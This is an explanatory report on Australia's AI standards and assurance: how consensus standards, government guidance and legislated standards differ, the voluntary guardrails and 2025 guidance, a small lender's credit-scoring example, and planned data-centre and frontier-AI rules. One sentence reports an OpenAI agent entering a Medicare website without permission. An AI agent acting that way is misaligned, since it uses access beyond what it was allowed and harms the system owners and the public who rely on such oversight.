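# National AI standards as a route to safe deployment: Australia's approach to AI assurance

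## What a standard is, and the three kinds Australia uses

A standard is a document that specifies how a product, a service or a way of working should be, in enough detail for different people to apply it in the same way. According to Standards Australia's *FAQs*, standards aim to make products, services and systems safe, consistent and reliable. Standards Australia is the country's main standards-writing body, and its catalogue has about 7,500 titles on subjects ranging from construction to water supply and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

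Australia has no general AI Act. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), until 2026 the country relied mainly on voluntary guidance and laws that apply to every technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI", and in November his government added safety duties for the developers of the most advanced models. Neither the standards nor the duties are law yet.

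The meaning of "standard" changes from one document to the next. In *Do all products have to meet Australian standards*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses "Australian Standards" as another name for voluntary standards. Standards Australia, which is not part of the government, sells its publications under the registered brand "Australian Standard". But in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) announced the Australian Standards for AI, a framework that the government is designing and that he promised would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 is advice from a government department. A company that reports that it "meets the Australian standard for AI" could therefore mean several things, some of which carry much more weight than others.

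International trade law avoids part of this confusion. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade calls a mandatory standard a "technical regulation", as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Technical infrastructure* notes. Australian AI policy has not adopted this usage, so readers have to work out from context whether a "standard" is mandatory.

### Three questions that tell the kinds apart

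Three questions do most of that sorting: who writes the document, who must follow it, and what happens to someone who breaks it.

A *consensus standard* comes from a committee of interested parties working under a standards body such as Standards Australia or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Anyone may propose a new standard to Standards Australia. If it approves the proposal, the work goes to a technical committee whose members represent suppliers, regulators, government departments, academics, consumers and other groups. Anyone may comment on the draft before the committee settles the text. Nobody has to follow the standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. If a supplier breaks a standard that its contract requires, the customer can sue. Even when a standard is voluntary, a business that falsely advertises compliance risks breaching the Australian Consumer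 Law, which forbids misleading conduct.

*Government guidance* is advice that a department publishes for others to follow. The department decides what to include and whom, if anyone, to consult. The guidance has no legal force of its own, even when it is called a "standard". An organisation that ignores it breaks no rule, but doing what it advises against may still break another law, such as one on privacy or discrimination.

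A *legislated standard* is a requirement that Parliament sets in an Act, or that a minister or regulator sets in an instrument made under one. It binds everyone the law covers, including those who objected to it, and a regulator can enforce it. For example, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces mandatory safety standards for certain consumer goods, and supplying goods that do not comply is an offence, as ACCC Product Safety's *About mandatory standards* explains. According to the ACCC, the government makes these standards only where evidence shows a high risk of serious injury, illness or death, so not every product on sale in Australia has to meet one.

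A consensus standard can gain legal force when regulation refers to it. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, federal, state or territory regulation refers to about a third of the documents in Standards Australia's catalogue. In those cases a committee wrote the standard and a legislature gave it force, so the body that wrote it is not the one that can punish a breach. Compliance with the other two thirds is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

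### Four cases

AS ISO/IEC 42001 is the consensus standard for managing AI. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published the text, and Standards Australia adopted it word for word as an Australian Standard (AS) on 16 February 2024. Experts from more than 50 countries worked on it, according to Standards Australia (2024). The Australian technical committee for AI is called IT-43 (Standards Australia, *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*). Like most consensus standards, the standard is copyrighted and sold, and Standards Australia offers a single-reader licence for $242.18 (*AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, 2024).

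It is a *management-system standard*, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how any particular product performs. Its chapters have titles such as "Leadership", "Planning" and "Internal audit". When Standards Australia announced the adoption, it told companies they could "ensure regulatory compliance" by adhering to the document. That claim was too strong, because only a law can decide that meeting a voluntary document satisfies a legal duty, and in February 2024 Australia had no AI Act that did so.

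The Voluntary AI Safety Standard appeared on 5 September 2024, the same day as a government paper proposing mandatory rules for AI in high-risk settings, according to Chambers and Partners' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (2024). It is written like a standard, with ten "guardrails", the government's word for process requirements on organisations that develop or use AI, and it sets out what developers and deployers "must do to comply" with them. (A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system; most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers.) But a government department wrote it in consultation with industry, no standards committee had to agree to it, and compliance was voluntary. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* shows that it also left out a check by outsiders.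 The tenth of the proposed mandatory guardrails called for conformity assessment, a formal examination of whether an organisation complies. The voluntary version's tenth guardrail was engagement with stakeholders instead, and it only encouraged the record keeping and testing that a future assessor would want to see.

By the three questions, this is guidance, but a cautious company still has a reason to follow it early, because the department said the document would set expectations for future legislation. The department also aligned the guardrails with ISO/IEC 42001 and with the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Guidance is quick to replace, and on 21 October 2025 the department published a simpler successor, the Guidance for AI Adoption, which no longer has the word "standard" in its title.

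Some standards are legally binding, such as the prudential standards of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and most superannuation (pension) funds. Acts of Parliament, including the Banking Act 1959, give APRA the power to write standards that these institutions must follow. If a bank does not comply, APRA can direct it to. APRA does not need a committee of interested parties to agree to its standards. These are legislated standards, although Parliament did not vote on their wording.

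The Australian Standards for AI are harder to classify because they do not exist yet. The government is writing them, with a new Office of AI coordinating the design. In September 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026) invited comment on proposed requirements for large data centres and AI training. The law firm Maddocks, in *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026), expects a mandatory national framework across all states and territories. It would cover large data centres and, under the November additions, *frontier AI companies*. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) gives this as the government's term for developers of the most technologically advanced models. A new regulator could enforce "significant penalties" against frontier companies for breaches, according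 to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

All of those answers describe what will or would happen under planned legislation. In July, Albanese planned to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* places the November duties in the same legislation, while EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing them. The Australian Standards for AI count as legislated standards only because the government intends to legislate them. Today nobody has to follow them, and a company that doesn't faces no consequences.

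| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS ISO/IEC 42001 (consensus standard) | International committees; Standards Australia adopts the text | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Nothing in itself; a contract claim, or a consumer-law case over a false claim, may follow |
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard, 2024 (government guidance) | Department of Industry | Nobody | Nothing in itself |
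| An APRA prudential standard (legislated standard) | APRA, under an Act | The banks, insurers or funds that it covers | APRA can direct the institution to comply |
| Australian Standards for AI (planned legislated standard) | The government, subject to Parliament | Nobody yet; large data centres and frontier AI companies under the proposals | Nothing yet; the proposals include penalties for frontier AI companies |

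The AI standards that the Digital Transformation Agency issues for government agencies do not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. The Digital Transformation Agency sets digital policy for the federal public service. Government policy requires agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI, and the *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) sets the format they must use. This obligation resembles an employer's instruction to staff more than a law, because it comes from policy and does not apply to private companies. The standards therefore belong with government guidance, although a government can make such guidance compulsory for its own agencies.

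### From a principle to a certificate: the case of a kettle

For every kind of standard, the same few terms describe how people check whether a product or organisation meets it. The terms come from industries much older than AI, and the example of an electric kettle is enough to explain them.

An example of a *principle* is that a kettle should not injure the person who uses it. Most people would agree with this, but it can't be tested because it does not specify which injuries to look for or how much risk is too much. A *requirement* turns part of the principle into a statement that an assessor can check on a particular kettle, such as that the current leaking to its metal body stays below a given number of milliamps under given conditions. A standard for kettles consists largely of such requirements, along with the methods of measurement.

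The numbers in household appliance standards come from TC 61, a technical committee of the IEC that writes the international series IEC 60335. Australia and New Zealand apply the series as AS/NZS 60335. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Role in the technical infrastructure* reports that Australian delegates have had substantial success on the committee, for example on fire tests, and that TC 61 accepted an Australian standard for steaming appliances. Regulators in many countries use the series to decide which appliances are safe to sell.

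*Conformity assessment* means showing whether the kettle meets the requirements. It can involve testing, inspection, audit or certification. A laboratory fills the kettle, runs it, measures the leakage and writes a report. A certification body may then examine the evidence and issue a certificate for that model of kettle.

The laboratory's instruments may be out of date, or its staff careless. *Accreditation* addresses this risk. An independent authority visits the laboratory or the certifier, examines its work and formally recognises that it is competent to carry out specific tasks. The accreditor does not need to test any kettles itself. An accredited body certifies the kettle, although people often use "accredited" and "certified" as if they meant the same thing.

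*Assurance*, finally, is the evidence, from any source, that justifies confidence in the product. For the kettle, it includes the maker's design records, the laboratory's report and the certificate. The maker's records alone are less persuasive than a report from an accredited laboratory, because the maker has an interest in passing and the laboratory has nothing to gain from the result. The term is equally broad in AI policy, so a company that offers "assurance" about its system may mean a self-completed checklist or an independent test.

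The arrangement is credible for kettles partly because so many separate bodies take part. The committee that writes the requirements does not run the tests, and Standards Australia neither tests nor certifies anything. The electrical safety regulator in each state or territory is responsible for the safety of electrical products sold there, and it does not depend on the maker's claims.

The shared vocabulary tends to hide that AS/NZS 60335 sets requirements for the appliance, while AS ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for the organisation. A certificate to the AI standard is closer to a certificate that a kettle factory is well run, with risks assessed, responsibilities assigned and audits carried out on time. A well-run factory probably makes safer kettles, but the certificate contains no measurements of the kettles themselves.

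### The institutions

Standards Australia, founded in 1922, is a non-profit company. Its members, more than 90 industry, government and consumer organisations, elect its board. A memorandum with the federal government, first signed in 1988, recognises it as the country's peak non-government standards body, but Standards Australia's *Who We Are* states that it does not "regulate, enforce, or certify compliance with standards". It represents Australia at ISO and the IEC, which together produce around 85% of all international standards. ISO is a network of national standards institutes from over 170 countries; the IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Standards Australia must base its own standards on international ones unless it has a good reason not to, such as climate, geography or a technological problem. Much of the AI standards text that Australian firms work from therefore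 comes from international committees on which Australia is one of many members.

Two bodies handle accreditation. The National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA) accredits testing laboratories, and the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand (JASANZ) accredits certification bodies, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *How do we know our products and services are regulated*. JASANZ operates under a 1991 treaty between the two countries. It has accredited more than 140 certification bodies, and its work covers both electrical equipment and AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand*.

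Within the federal government, the work is spread more widely. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the 2024 voluntary standard and manages the government's relationship with the standards and accreditation bodies, as its *Australia's standards and conformance infrastructure* sets out. Its National AI Centre helps businesses adopt AI responsibly. The Digital Transformation Agency is responsible for the government's own use of AI. It has published the transparency standard and a technical standard that covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. The agency presented the technical standard as support for public agencies that build services on AI (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

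The Australian AI Safety Institute is the government's centre of technical expertise on AI risk. The ministers responsible, Ayres and Charlton (2025), tasked it in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* with evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and advising where laws might need to change. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported that it would begin work by early 2026. Its role is to assess and advise alongside existing regulators.

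The Office of AI is the newest of these bodies. Albanese set it up in his own department on the day he announced the Australian Standards for AI. It coordinates the design of the standards and the legislation across government. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, it is also to "unlock AI training in Australia". The office is therefore responsible for both drafting rules for an industry and attracting that industry to the country. Governments often combine these aims, and they need not conflict, but readers of the eventual standards will want to know which aim shaped a given clause.

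None of these institutions is responsible for enforcing AI safety rules against developers. Regulators such as the ACCC and APRA can act within their own fields, but a dedicated AI safety regulator is still a proposal.

### Chronology

Baker McKenzie reads the July 2026 announcements as a shift away from the National AI Plan, which the government had published only seven months earlier. The preference for voluntary documents gave way in that time.

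- **2019:** The government publishes its AI Ethics Principles, which are voluntary.
- **16 February 2024:** Standards Australia adopts ISO/IEC 42001 as an Australian Standard.
- **5 September 2024:** The government releases the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposes mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.
- **21 October 2025:** The Department of Industry publishes the Guidance for AI Adoption, successor to the 2024 standard.
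- **25 November 2025:** Ministers announce the Australian AI Safety Institute.
- **December 2025:** The National AI Plan favours voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws over a comprehensive AI framework.
- **15 July 2026:** Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and sets up the Office of AI.
- **10 November 2026:** Albanese announces safety duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them.

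## Voluntary guidance for business, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025 the Australian government published three sets of voluntary guidance for businesses on using AI responsibly. The first was a short list of principles. The second, published in 2024, had more than a hundred numbered clauses, and the third rewrote it for businesses that wanted something easier to use. Also in 2024, the government proposed making nearly the same rules compulsory for high-risk uses of AI. It consulted on the proposal for four weeks but did not legislate it.

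### Eight principles

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the AI Ethics Principles in November 2019. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2024 report on AI, lists all eight:

1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
2. Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
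3. Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
4. Privacy protection and security: they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
5. Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
6. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
7. Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it.
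8. Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answer for the outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee the system.

These principles are too general to test. A lender that accepts the fairness principle, for example, still does not know which applicants to compare. In 2021 the department tried out the principles with businesses to learn what made them hard to apply.

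In 2023 the government asked for views on regulating AI and received 510 submissions. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the overwhelming view was that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

### Ten guardrails

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 turned the principles into tasks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* sets out the clauses in groups and marks most groups with the ethics principles they serve. Much of the work is paperwork, and more than a dozen clauses begin with the words "Create and document". A business that followed them all would end up with roughly these records:

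| Guardrail | What the organisation does | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Appoints an overall owner for AI, writes a strategy for using it and for complying with the law, trains staff | A statement of who is responsible for what; an AI policy; an analysis of training needs |
| 2. Risk management | Decides how much risk it will tolerate, assesses each system in its particular use, reassesses after adding controls | Written risk criteria; a risk assessment for each system, with an impact assessment where people could come to harm |
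| 3. Data and security | Checks the quality and origin of data, protects personal information, secures systems against attack | A record of data sources and usage rights; notes on how it applied the Australian Privacy Principles |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Sets criteria, tests before deployment, monitors afterwards, decides whether the system needs audits | A registry of acceptance criteria; a test report; a signed authorisation to deploy; monitoring logs; any audit report |
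| 5. Human control | Puts a competent person with power to intervene in charge of each system | The person's name; written rules for oversight and intervention |
| 6. Informing users | Tells people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content | A disclosure policy; a note of how each system signals that AI is in use |
| 7. Challenge | Gives people a way to object and get a response | A complaints process; reviews of the complaints received |
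| 8. Supply chain | Exchanges information with suppliers about limits, tests and faults | Contract terms; the supplier's technical documents |
| 9. Records | Keeps enough information for an outsider to assess compliance | An inventory of every AI system, with owners, purposes, risks, test results and review dates |
| 10. Stakeholders | Works out whom each system may affect, and whether it could harm or exclude them | A list of affected groups; an evaluation of bias and accessibility for each system |

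Guardrail 4 comes closest to the requirements in a kettle standard. Before testing, the organisation writes acceptance criteria, which are the results a system must achieve for the organisation to treat each possible harm as under control. The criteria should be "specific, objective and verifiable". Each needs a link to a harm in the risk assessment, a threshold, and a reason for that threshold. If the assessment raised fairness concerns, the criteria should include a measure of fairness.

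The organisation then tests the system on data that resembles real use and played no part in training. For general-purpose systems such as chatbots, it adds red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The person accountable for the system decides whether the results justify deployment. If the risk is high enough to need an audit, someone outside the development team leads it.

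But the organisation sets its own thresholds. A lender could accept a wide gap between men's and women's approval rates, record its reasons and satisfy guardrail 4, though it might still break discrimination law. An assessor could confirm that the lender met its threshold, but would have little basis in the guardrails for calling the threshold too lax.

Most deployers buy their AI, so they can't do all of this themselves. The department added procurement notes that advise buyers to write the supplier's duties into the contract, including data management and who monitors the system. This suits customers with bargaining power. A small business that subscribes to an overseas product on standard terms probably can't insist on seeing test results, as a large bank probably can. Guardrail 8 also lets developers withhold commercially sensitive information.

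### The proposal to make guardrails mandatory

In the companion paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued for binding rules, describing the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It proposed duties for both developers and deployers that would apply before anyone was harmed, but only in high-risk settings. Businesses could keep using AI to route parcels or monitor the weather without new obligations.

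To identify high-risk uses, the department proposed a set of principles and asked whether to use a list of named uses instead. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary* reproduces the principles. An organisation would consider whether its use of AI risked adverse effects on:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something of similar significance to them
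- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law

It would then consider how severe and how extensive those effects could be.

Credit scoring would very likely have qualified, because being refused a loan can matter a great deal to the applicant. Many other uses would have been debatable. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body that supported the proposal, wanted to know where the thresholds lay and whether organisations would assess themselves. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, cannot foresee every use, so the department sought views on a separate definition for these models.

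The first nine mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth covered conformity assessment instead of stakeholder engagement, so the mandatory set had no separate guardrail on consulting the people a system affects.

The department offered three ways to give the guardrails legal force. Parliament could add them separately to the existing laws for each field, such as those for lenders and medical devices. It could pass a framework Act and amend existing laws to fit it. Or it could pass a single AI Act that applied across the economy.

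The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Even the technology association AIIA (2024) urged the government to introduce the guardrails before the next election. The Tech Council preferred options that drew on established regulators. The consumer group ACCAN supported mandatory rules for the whole economy that would apply before harm occurred (*Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, 2024). The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, called the consultation paper "thoughtfully prepared" (*Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings*, 2024).

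### From ten guardrails to six practices

While the mandatory proposal was pending, the National AI Centre rewrote the voluntary standard. Experienced users of AI had found the ten guardrails useful for comparing their procedures, but most businesses that gave feedback, especially smaller firms, wanted something shorter and more practical. The centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. Its detailed version is for governance and technical staff. Organisations new to AI can start with the shorter *Guidance for AI Adoption: Foundations* (2025), which has 30 steps, 13 of them labelled "Getting started".

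The centre published a table that matches the old clauses to the new ones. Simplified, it looks like this:

| 2025 practice | Main 2024 sources | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Guardrail 1, most of 5, part of 8 | Developers' duties to the organisations that use their systems |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Guardrails 7 and 10, part of 2 | Channels for deployers to report problems to developers |
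| 3. Measure and manage risks | Guardrail 2 | Screening of systems by risk; reporting of serious incidents |
| 4. Share essential information | Guardrails 6 and 9, most of 8 | Information that developers of general-purpose AI should share |
| 5. Test and monitor | Guardrails 3 and 4 | Safety evaluations for general-purpose AI |
| 6. Maintain human control | Single clauses of 1 and 9 | Rules for shutting systems down; fallback arrangements |

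Guardrail 5 was largely about naming a responsible person, so most of it went into practice 1 rather than practice 6, its apparent successor. Much of practice 6 is new. An organisation should now decide in advance what would make it switch a system off, who would decide, and how work would continue afterwards.

The additions for developers are also substantial. A company that builds general-purpose AI should test whether its model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether users can bypass its restrictions. The 2024 text had left most guidance for developers to a later version.

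The National Artificial Intelligence Centre says the new guidance incorporates every practice in the old standard. It does seem to cover the same topics, but its section on testing is much less detailed, which would make it harder for an assessor to apply. The 2024 clauses on acceptance criteria called for a threshold, a link to a particular harm and a written justification. The 2025 version calls for "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the intended use, context and risks. It also omits the instruction to test on data the system was not trained on and the list of what a test report should contain.

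Record keeping no longer has its own heading, although the register of AI systems under practice 4 serves much of the same purpose. The new guidance is also less strict about partial adoption. In 2024, fully adopting the standard meant adopting all ten guardrails, whereas *Foundations* advises organisations to start on all six practices and add more over time. This is sensible for a café or a small charity, but it makes a company's claim to "follow the guidance" hard to check.

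### A small lender buys a credit-scoring tool

Suppose a lender with twenty staff buys a tool that scores applicants on their income, spending and repayment history, and staff approve applications that score above a cut-off. The guidance uses a bank's home-loan decisions as an example of higher-risk AI, so the lender has reason to take all six practices seriously.

The lender first assigns accountability. The general manager becomes the overall owner of AI and adapts the National AI Centre's template into a short policy, while the head of credit takes responsibility for this tool. The contract with the supplier sets out who monitors the scores and who fixes faults, but the lender remains accountable for its lending decisions.

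Under practice 2, the lender considers which people the tool could treat badly. Recent migrants and young adults may have short credit histories, and parents returning to work may have gaps in their income. The lender gives every unsuccessful applicant a way to question the decision and gives a staff member the power to reopen the file. It also looks for patterns in complaints, because several from recent migrants may point to a fault in the tool rather than a mistake in one file.

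For practice 3, the lender works through screening questions, where each "yes" indicates higher risk. Does the system make a decision with a legal or significant effect on someone? Does it use personal information? The answer to both is yes, so the lender carries out a full risk assessment. This should also cover the consequences of not using the tool, because the staff who previously made these decisions may have been biased too. The lender decides to use the score only for small loans at first and to have a person review every refusal.

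Under Practice 4, the lender enters the tool in its AI register, tells applicants that software helps to assess them, and explains refusals in terms they can understand. Explaining refusals may be difficult if the supplier won't reveal how the score works. The guidance recommends choosing more explainable systems where possible, which is easiest to do before signing the contract. From 10 December 2026, the law will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and what personal information they use to make them.

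Testing, practice 5, is probably where a firm of this size will struggle most. *Foundations* advises buyers to ask the supplier for proof of testing and then to run their own tests. The lender can run its past applications through the tool and see how often it would have rejected people who went on to repay. It can also compare results for men and women, or for older and younger applicants, though it first has to choose a measure of fairness, which is itself difficult. Its records are also incomplete, because they show whether approved borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. The lender keeps checking the tool once it is in use, since a change in the economy or in its customers could make the scores less accurate. Because the risk is high, it should also consider paying for an independent test.

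Finally, the lender keeps people in control. Loan officers learn where the tool tends to go wrong and when to override it. The head of credit can suspend the tool, and staff keep the old manual process ready in case that happens.

A lender that did all this could give a decent account of its tool. But the guidance does not require the lender to show that account to anyone outside the firm, and the lender could stop after writing the policy. The guidance also gives the lender no power to demand the supplier's test results. If the supplier refuses to share them, the lender can only buy from someone else. An applicant who is refused a loan has no way of knowing which steps the lender skipped.

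### Existing laws or an AI Act?

The government proposed mandatory guardrails because of these weaknesses, but then let the proposal lapse. Its later documents follow an argument associated with the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, that gaps in existing law should be found and filled before writing laws specific to AI. The commission's submission on the 2024 proposal covered the definition of high risk and the three legal options (Productivity Commission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings*, 2024). The Australian Institute of Company Directors told the Senate committee that the commission had also advised against rules stricter than those overseas.

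The case for starting with existing law is reasonable. A lender that refuses women because they are women breaks discrimination law whether a person or a program makes the decision. A separate AI law could duplicate such rules, and businesses would have to work out which one applied. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay argued for using and adapting existing laws first, then regulating any gaps or new issues that AI had created. The Financial Services Council did not want extra red tape where industry-specific rules already dealt with the risks. Some of the firmest support for adapting existing laws came from large developers of general-purpose models, who would have had the most to do under a strict AI Act.

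The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence heard these arguments and rejected them in its final report of November 2024. It recommended the third of the department's options, a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. The law would define high risk by principles and include a non-exhaustive list of examples. The committee wanted that list to include general-purpose models, including large language models.

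The committee opposed amending laws one by one mainly because it thought some rights and protections would "fall through the cracks" as governments chose which areas to reform first. AI was also changing so quickly that Parliament might have to keep revising many Acts. The committee accepted that a single Act could duplicate existing law, but thought the gain in coordination outweighed this drawback. It still wanted targeted amendments in higher-risk areas, such as workplace relations and health and safety law.

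Legal scholars had also helped to make the case for specific rules. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) notes that the government's temporary expert group on AI included the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson. According to the department's proposals paper, the group agreed that AI differs from other software in ways that justify a specific regulatory response. The paper's own reasons were legal. Many existing laws assume that a human acts or decides, so they leave the responsibilities of developers and deployers unclear. People may also be unable to enforce their rights if they cannot find out how a system reached its decision. Academics at the UNSW Allens Hub, a technology-law centre, gave the committee an example from disability support, where systems built around statistical norms have difficulty with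 people whose lives do not fit those norms.

The two sides differed mostly over timing. Discrimination law already forbids the lender to use a biased tool, so someone looking for harms that no law covers would find no gap. But an applicant can use that law only after being refused the loan, and only if she suspects that the tool was biased. The mandatory guardrails would have required the lender to test the tool for bias before using it. Filling gaps in existing law could achieve the same thing only if the government counts the lack of a duty to test as a gap.

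The safety chapter of the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. The new AI Safety Institute would advise the regulators, and the six practices would remain voluntary. The chapter cites a Treasury review, which found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as strongly as it protects buyers of other goods and services. This is useful evidence about consumer law, but it does not settle whether privacy or discrimination law is adequate, or whether anyone should have to test a high-risk system before using it. The government kept the option of further regulation and promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if necessary.

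The committee waited about sixteen months for a formal reply, which came on 1 April 2026. In it, the Australian Government (2026) neither accepted nor rejected the call for an AI Act. It discussed the committee's three recommendations on high-risk AI together with nine others, and repeated that established laws would remain the foundation. It gave the AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years and promised continued talks with employers, unions and experts about AI at work. Three and a half months later, the Prime Minister announced that Australia would have mandatory AI standards.

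## The AI standards Australia plans to legislate

The Australian Standards for AI began as rules about electricity and water. When Albanese announced them in July 2026, he promised "clear rules for large data centres" and protection for writers, artists and journalists. He mentioned safety mostly as another requirement that the standards would make easier to check. Detailed safety duties for AI developers followed four months later, after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare website without permission. The planned legislation therefore combines rules for data centres with rules for the companies that make the most advanced models.

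### Large data centres

Under the July plan, large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, use less power when the grid needs it and use water as efficiently as possible. In its September consultation paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also wanted them to engage with local communities and help build skills. Owners would get streamlined approvals in exchange, according to the law firm Corrs in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*. National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state and territory leaders, agreed on 26 August to develop the standards together. It left open some questions about where the electricity would come from, according to W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026).

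Mills (2026) reports in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* that the consultation paper would exempt data centres below 30 megawatts, which is very roughly the average consumption of 40,000 Australian homes. Data centres between 30 and 100 megawatts would face the basic energy and water rules. The heavier obligations, on community engagement and workforce development, would start above 100 megawatts, or when one owner's data centres total 150 megawatts. These figures come from a news report on a proposal, and the bill may use others. Before the paper came out, the law firm Clayton Utz, in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, expected the rules to exempt small sites and computers that a business keeps on its own premises, and expected consultation to settle the thresholds.

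A threshold in megawatts makes sense for protecting the grid, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. A 200-megawatt data centre may do only low-risk work, such as storing bank records, while an overseas company can sell Australians an advanced model without owning a building in Australia.

For safety, then, the government needs to define the model or its developer, and its current definition is loose. In official documents, frontier AI means whichever models are the most advanced at the time, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). This definition never goes out of date, but a developer slightly behind the leaders can't tell whether it is covered. A model could also drop out of the definition when a better one appears, even though it would be as dangerous as before. European law instead uses the amount of computation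 that went into training the model. Australia could do the same, or let the regulator publish a list of the companies it considers frontier developers.

### Conditions for training AI in Australia

In training, a developer builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, often on thousands of chips. The government wants more training to happen in Australia, and it wants to attach conditions. In August, Clayton Utz noted that the federal government had affirmed conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but could not tell what the phrase referred to. The September paper grouped the conditions under three headings: security and safety, local capability, and creative work.

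Companies that train frontier models in Australia may have to meet minimum security and safety expectations and disclose "reportable" AI incidents to the authorities, according to Mills. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) also lists frontier model safety among the subjects of the consultation. The terms "minimum" and "reportable" will need definitions before an assessor can check compliance with either requirement.

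The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament set up in August 2026, proposed a more concrete condition in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended that security agencies get early access to new models before companies could train them in Australia, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. It is easy to establish whether an agency received access, but harder to establish whether that access was early, because a model changes throughout training, and an agency that tests it halfway through tests a different system from the one the public eventually uses.

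Conditions on training in Australia do not apply to a company that trains its models elsewhere. Most of the planned law's safety benefit will probably come from the duties announced in November, which apply to companies that operate in Australia, wherever they train their models.

The second heading covers investment in local capability, skills, research and innovation. In the consultation paper, the department describes "sovereign AI capability" as developing AI in Australia, working with leading foreign developers and adopting AI across the economy. It thinks all three depend on secure data centres in Australia. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the parliamentary committee later recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use. This could easily become a testable requirement. The law would set the percentage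 of a data centre's computing hours to be reserved, specify who could apply for them and at what price, and require the owner to keep a log. A company could much more easily meet an obligation to "invest in skills" in name only, by counting a scholarship or a training video.

Local investment might improve safety indirectly, though it would not by itself make any model safer. Australia needs people who can test advanced models, and few people learn to do that without access to the models and a lot of computing power.

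The third heading, creative work, has produced the most open conflict. Australia has no general fair use defence in copyright law and has declined to adopt a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works to analyse them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this means a developer that trains a large model on copyrighted material in Australia without express consent cannot be sure it is acting lawfully. In July, Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. Corrs took the announcements as confirmation that the government would not introduce an exception.

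Two months later, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that Labor, the governing party, was considering allowing AI training on local content. (The magazine belongs to the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers.) The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the government could allow training under a compulsory payment scheme. But artists who were paid but could not refuse the use of their work would have less control than the July statement implied.

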